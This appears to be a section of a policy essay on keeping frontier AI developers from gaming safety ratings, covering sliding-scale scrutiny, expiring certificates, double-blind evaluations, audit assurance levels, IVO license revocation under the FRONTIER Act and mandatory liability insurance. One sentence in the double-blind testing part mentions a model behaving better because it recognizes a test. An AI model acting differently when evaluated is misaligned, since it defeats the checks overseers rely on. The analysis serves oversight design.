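Suppose a regulator inspects developers that score below 60 out of 100 with probability 0.8 and all others with probability 0.4. If an unsafe developer loses 10 when inspected, raising its score from 59 to 60 reduces its expected loss by 4. If the probability instead falls steadily from 0.8 at a score of 0 to 0.4 at a score of 100, the same point reduces its expected loss by only 0.04.

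If scrutiny changes in gradual steps with a developer's safety rating, a developer just below a cutoff has much less to gain from gaming its score. Small errors in the rating also matter less. For example, OpenAI's 2.28 on the Future of Life Institute's index would bring almost the same scrutiny as a 2.3.

The disadvantage of the sliding scale is that every developer gains a little from every point. A developer with a score of 90, which had no reason to game its rating further under the cutoff, now has one if faking a point costs less than 0.04. A sliding scale therefore works badly with ratings that developers can raise easily, for example by rewording documents. It is also harder to explain than two tiers.

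The same idea can apply to payments. Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory fee for each large training run, mainly to deal with disasters too big to insure. The fee would depend on "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for more efficient algorithms. If the fee started near zero at the threshold and rose gradually, developers would gain little by keeping a model just below the threshold. But effective compute is harder to measure than raw computing power, which gives developers more room to dispute the measurement.

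### Ratings that expire

A developer with a permanent rating can become safe, collect the reward and then relax. In the earlier example, after five years about 40% of safe developers had let their practices slip. If ratings expired every six months and reviewers caught every lapse, at most about 5% would have slipped by the next review.

Brundage and colleagues suggest different schedules for different parts of a company:

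- Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year.
- Training runs, releases and serious incidents would trigger their own reviews.
- Automated monitoring would continuously check things that change quickly, such as how a model behaves for customers.

They also propose that a certificate list the conditions it depends on, including the model version and its safeguards. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it.

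The FRONTIER Act combines a fixed schedule with reviews after major changes. An IVO would have to report at least every six months, however well the developer had done before. If the IVO decided that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the government and the developer. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident.

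Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should trigger a new review. A developer might split one big change into ten small ones, so a rule should assess all changes since the last review together. The rule should also let developers make urgent safety fixes immediately, with review afterward. Otherwise, developers may delay the fixes to keep their certificates.

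Reporting an incident should lead to a review without automatically lowering the developer's rating, so that developers don't avoid looking for incidents. Failing to report one should also carry a penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of delay. This would deter concealment only if someone is likely to discover the incident.

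### Tests that developers can't see

Secret tests make it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions. But an evaluator that tests a model through the developer's own systems has to send its questions to those systems, and running the test elsewhere requires the developer to hand over the model.

Google DeepMind tried a way around this in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in a protected computing environment where Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's parameters. The evaluators were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an auditing research institute, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that made the software. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with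 unpublished prompts, and Google could not see the model's responses either.

In Truong and colleagues' model of secret testing, the benefit of secrecy fades as the developer sees more of the tests. Double-blind testing could greatly slow this, because the developer may learn only the scores. The evaluator would still need new tests from time to time, since a developer that gets enough scores can work out what raises them.

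The pilot used a small model, and the protected environment ran on Google's own cloud service. Cryptographic checks are supposed to prevent Google from looking inside, but outsiders may want to see the method work on another company's hardware. Secrecy also doesn't prove that the developer submitted the model it sells to customers, or stop a model from behaving better because it recognizes a test.

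Secret tests are less useful to developers, because a developer that can't see which questions its model failed will find it harder to fix the problem and can't challenge a badly written question. Evaluators could publish old tests after replacing them, so that others could check the tests' quality. They would have to keep some tests permanently secret, because questions about biological weapons can be dangerous in themselves.

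### Separating raters from inspectors

One body could rate developers while another sends the inspectors. An agency may be reluctant to prove its own ratings wrong, but a separate body loses nothing by contradicting them. This arrangement requires two teams, and developers may have to answer the same questions twice. It also achieves little if the second body just follows the ratings, as insurance regulators did when they based capital requirements on inflated private grades. Publishing how often inspections contradict the ratings would make this problem easier to notice.

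The FRONTIER Act separates these roles only partly. The developer would hire the IVO, which would decide how often to report, as long as it did so at least every six months. An IVO that wants to keep its client might never report more often than that. But it would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back a bad one. Officials could also order a second assessment to check the findings.

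Who sets the standard also matters, because a tester that writes its own can lower it to please clients. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares proposals on this point. OpenAI's would have a federal AI center set only the audit method, while Anthropic's and a broader House proposal would have the center define the safety outcomes as well. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs), prefers the second approach because it settles what counts as safe enough.

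Developers would have less influence over auditors if they couldn't choose them. Gujarat's pollution regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funds evaluations of development programs. Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of payment for auditors, including insurers, a regulator's fund and an industry levy. They don't recommend one yet, because there is little evidence about how well most of them work.

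### Rewarding disclosure and progress

Instead of tying support to a high or low rating, a regulator can support developers that reveal their problems or make verified improvements.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that its records contain evidence of a serious problem. Searching them costs 1, and it must report whatever it finds. If it doesn't search and the regulator inspects it with probability 0.4, its expected loss is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. Whether it searches depends on what happens after it reports a problem:

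| Loss after reporting a problem | Expected cost of searching | Expected cost of not searching | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as if an inspector had found it | 6 | 2 | Don't search |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Search |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Search |

Lenient treatment works here only because the developer expects inspections. If the probability of inspection were 0.1, the developer would lose only 0.5 on average by not searching, so it wouldn't search even if the regulator forgave everything.

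If developers lose nothing when they report a problem, they have less reason to prevent it, so it is better to keep a small loss. The regulator should also give little credit for trivial reports, or developers may submit too many of them. To discourage silence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors assume the worst, within fair procedures, when a company refuses access without a good reason.

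Rewards for progress go only to developers whose safety scores rise. If a regulator gives one unit of reward for each verified point of improvement, a developer that goes from 30 to 50 earns 20 units, while one that stays at 80 earns nothing. But the first developer could let its score fall back to 30, raise it to 50 again, and earn another 20. Rewarding only improvement beyond a developer's best previous score prevents this.

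A developer might still score low on purpose in the first assessment. The regulator can make this harder by using a score from before it announced the program. This kind of support is also expensive because it needs two careful assessments instead of one. Developers that were already safe will receive little, which may seem unfair but leaves more money for improvements that might not happen otherwise.

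### How thorough audits need to be

Some audits are too shallow to justify any cut in scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with costs that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Typical audit | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months of testing one system, with limited internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
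| AAL-2 | Several months, with staff interviews and internal records | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas the auditors did not sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks on hardware and records, designed to catch deception | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods unknown to the designers |

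Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-2 auditors can catch a company that reports only its best test results, but they still assume it isn't actively deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

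They also advise using higher audit levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. Tying inspections to a rating creates that incentive. A regulator that reduced inspections after a good AAL-1 audit would be relying on the developer's honesty just when dishonesty had become more profitable. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are better used to find problems than to justify exempting developers from further checks.

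The cost is small for the companies. Auditing fifteen developers at AAL-2 once a year would cost at least $15 million in total. A developer that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for IVO assessments spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add about 0.03%. Finding qualified auditors is harder than funding the audits, and if the auditing industry expands too quickly, it may sell superficial audits.

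### Revoking a verifier's license

If developers choose their own IVOs, the government needs some way to punish lenient ones. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified failed to limit catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. An IVO could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution, and the failure happened because the developer didn't carry it out.

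Like the vigilant payments in Bova et al.'s model, this rule penalizes IVOs for problems they miss without paying them for each one they find. The exception also gives an IVO a reason to report problems in writing. An IVO may list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, but a warning would count only if the IVO had also recommended an adequate remedy.

The rule works only if officials discover what IVOs miss. Suppose an IVO's license is worth $10 million in future profits, and leniency brings in an extra $1 million a year. Leniency is profitable unless officials have more than a 10% chance each year of discovering it and revoking the license. Catastrophes are too rare for officials to rely on them to identify careless IVOs, so officials would have to repeat some assessments themselves or pay someone else to.

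Revocation would also be the main threat to an IVO. The bill protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for willful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. This could attract firms to a risky new business, but it means an honest but careless IVO pays no damages. Officials may hesitate to revoke a license if there are only two or three IVOs and a developer would struggle to replace the one it lost.

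The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that officials who could reliably judge IVOs' technical work would hardly need IVOs. This objection is good but probably goes too far, because repeating a sample of assessments takes fewer experts than doing them all. Freedman and Hadfield argue in Fortune (2026) that the bill would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers to the field. That could eventually ease the shortage of experts, but IVOs would still have a reason to please their clients.

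### Mandatory liability insurance

Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay for the harm, so it has its own reason to detect gaming.

Suppose an insurance policy pays up to $10 billion. A safe developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss that large, and an unsafe one has a 3% chance. The insurer expects to pay out $100 million a year for the first and $300 million for the second. If an unsafe developer convinces the insurer that it is safe, the insurer loses about $200 million a year on average. The insurer could therefore justify spending a lot to check whether a developer is safe, while an auditor on a fixed fee would lose nothing directly by getting it wrong.

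Insurance can reward a safe developer with a lower premium without reducing inspections. This resembles the cash prize in the earlier example, where gaming stopped being profitable because inspections continued. Weil expects insurers to keep monitoring developers while the insurers' own money is at risk and to charge more when a model is hard to evaluate. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment.

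Whether insurers would do this is uncertain. They need to know which models a customer runs and whether its safeguards exist. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says they can't currently see either. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI.

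Weil replies that insurers have covered satellites and nuclear reactors without a history of losses, and that they can charge more when they have little evidence. He also accepts that bearing risk doesn't guarantee careful verification. Insurers need enough capital to pay claims, and developers have to bear part of each loss so they still have a reason to be careful. Experience with cyber insurance suggests that a law would also have to give insurers access to developers' systems.

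Insurance does much less to prevent the worst disasters. If a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, and its policy pays at most $10 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the insurer's expected payment is only $10 million, so the premium would reflect 1% of the expected harm.

Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests further measures, including public oversight of extreme risks. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. This would give each a reason to watch the others. Courts could also award heavy damages after near misses, although this might give developers more reason to hide near misses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds, whose buyers provide money in advance to cover a defined disaster.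 These investors would have a reason to study the risk, but only for losses up to the amount they invested.
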